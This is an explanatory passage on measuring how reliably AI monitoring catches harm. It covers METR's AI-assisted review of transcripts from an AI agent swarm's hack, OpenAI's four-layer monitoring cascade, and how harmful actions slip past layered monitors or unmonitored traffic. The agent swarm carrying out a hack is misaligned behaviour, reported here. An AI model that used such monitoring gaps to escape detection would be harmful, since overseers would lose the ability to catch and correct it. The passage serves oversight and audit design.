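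Some agent logs are so long that people have little choice but to use a model to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR had AI agents read the transcripts and was still unsure whether their answers were reliable. The whole analysis cost roughly $400,000. A developer in this position can have people check the model's labels on random excerpts, including excerpts where the model found nothing.

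### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described a system with four automated layers for its internal traffic. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, which is followed by a human response.

If each layer in a chain of four passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, only 81% would reach a person. Reviewers would see none of the other 19%, so their labels would be subject to verification bias from every layer.

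OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitoring. Tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks can measure each layer's miss rate on known kinds of harm. Red-teaming can expose weaknesses that no earlier incident involved, but the testers' success rate depends on their skill and effort, so it does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. Only the audits can estimate how much harm the system is missing now, subject to the sample sizes above. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fixed tests, which measure known risks, and monitoring, which shows how models behave during training and deployment.

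An audit of a layered system should sample separately from the cases each layer allowed. In the invented cascade, the monitor allows 978,050 actions, 50 of them harmful, and the stronger model allows 19,635, 35 of them harmful. A random sample of 1,000 actions has a 5% chance of including at least one harmful action if it is drawn from those the monitor allowed, and an 84% chance if it is drawn from those the stronger model allowed. If the developer drew one random sample from all allowed actions, about 98% of it would be actions the monitor allowed, leaving little evidence about the stronger model's errors.

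Traffic that skips the system also needs its own sample. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. "Most" could mean 60% or 99%, and the monitor's recall applies only to the traffic it covers.
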